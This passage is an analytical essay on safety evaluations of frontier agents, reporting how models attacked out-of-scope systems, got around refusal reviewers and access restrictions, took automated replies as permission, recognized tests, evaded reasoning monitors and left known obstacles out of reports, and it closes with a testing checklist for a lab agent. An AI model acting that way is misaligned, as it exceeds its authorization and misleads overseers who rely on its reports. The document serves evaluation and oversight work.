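The three Claude models in Anthropic's review responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 recognized this too, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, a research prototype, stopped, though Anthropic still thought it had gone too far. This looks like progress, but the evidence is only one incident per model.

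### GPT-6 Astra under temptation

AISI designed a simulation based on these incidents. The model under test faced a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated all the network's replies, so the model could not reach any real system. OpenAI's filters were off here too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested before its public release, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

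OpenAI's own tests put the two newer models in the opposite order. The first three rows show results at the highest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from a second model that reviews risky commands | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system that held the answer to a very hard problem | 55.4% | 0% |
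| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an attack on out-of-scope software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Some of the reversal may come from counting completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and Astra is a much better hacker. GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it stayed in scope or that it lacked the skill to leave. But Help Net Security also quotes AISI as finding that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

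OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, gives a lower figure for AISI's test, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may come from different versions of the experiment. The wording of the scope mattered a great deal. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the Internet more explicitly, attacks fell to two in 500, although that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%.

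Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead relying only on automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. In a laboratory, an agent might likewise treat an automatic reply from the manager's mailbox, such as "I'm away, please use your judgement", as approval for sample 201.

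Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. AISI wasn't sure how much this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about what it would do on real networks. But Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion about a real network, which is a good reason to count such attacks as violations anyway.

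A model that recognizes a test can also look better behaved than it is. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined Astra over three days and found that it mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

### The next two versions

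In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their Internet access. OpenAI took this step even though it had spent months training its models to respect boundaries.

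GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI rated it "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to get that rating.

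Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks developers are losing ground if a newer model scores the same as an older one. He has a point, because a model that recognizes more tests should find them easier to pass. For the electrolyte agent, obstacles left out of its reports are at least as worrying. Its goal gives credit for honestly reporting failure, and the company can't award that credit sensibly if the report omits that half the cells leaked.

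### Trained norms and missing evidence

The agents in these tests had learned written norms about scope, and the norms clearly had some effect. Astra solved only 1.3% of OpenAI's hard hacking problems legitimately, but it left the off-limits system alone and nearly always accepted failure. OpenAI wrote the tests on refusals and warnings after training, so the model couldn't have learned those particular cases.

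Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, isn't encouraged by rates that fall from high to almost zero. In a comment quoted by Transformer, he compares this to "whack-a-mole", with developers suppressing particular misbehaviors but leaving the underlying drives in place. OpenAI replies in part that it didn't build training exercises to match the off-limits test, although it does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in general. It cautions that zero attacks on two planted systems is limited evidence about anything else. AISI's simulation gives Greenblatt some support, because a different temptation produced a high rate in the same model.

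A trained norm therefore seems to reduce violations by an amount that depends on the task, the wording and the length of the run. Nobody can yet predict the violation rate for one kind of temptation from the rate for another.

These results provide very little evidence about architectural limits, because the agents had almost none. Each was a general model with broad knowledge of computers and people. The tests don't show whether an agent that had learned only electrochemistry would leave its scope less often, or whether it would rebuild the missing knowledge over a 60-day search. To find out, researchers would need to train two similar agents, one restricted and one not, and give both the same temptations.

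In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect didn't necessarily survive further training. That April, it had put an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to conceal the agent's location. The agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research. Hiding the laboratory staff from an electrolyte agent could be just as difficult.

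### A checklist for the electrolyte agent

The company can call the agent finished for this one assignment when it has done the following.

1. **Scope.** List every machine, account and sample the agent may use, and state that everything else is forbidden. Tell the agent that an automatic reply never counts as permission.
2. **Ability.** Test for persuasion, for breaking into computers and for building other agents, with at least the tools and computing of the real assignment. Record a failure as "not found".
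3. **Retraining.** Try to bring out each ability in a sealed copy of the agent, and compare it with a model known to lack that ability. Delete the copy afterwards.
4. **Ordinary work.** Replay past laboratory days and check the agent's actions against the instrument logs. Its own account of what it did isn't enough.
5. **Temptation.** Leave 203 vials in the cabinet. Leave a colleague's account open. Give the agent a best cell that fails at cycle 960 with two days to go, and have the manager refuse its request for more time.
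6. **Numbers.** Choose the acceptable violation rate before testing. Run at least 300 different scenarios for a bound of 1%, and leave out any run in which the agent didn't notice the forbidden route.
7. **Fixes.** After any violation, find the cause, change the agent and start counting again with new scenarios.
8. **Length.** Include several runs of the full 60 days, and repeat the temptations near the end.
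9. **Barriers.** Check the locks, the network and the computing cut-off separately, on the assumption that the agent will want to get past them.
10. **Reports.** Plant a few faults, such as a leaking cell or a badly calibrated instrument, and see whether the agent mentions them on day 60.
11. **Stopping.** Give somebody on every shift the authority to pause the work, and practise doing it while cells are running.
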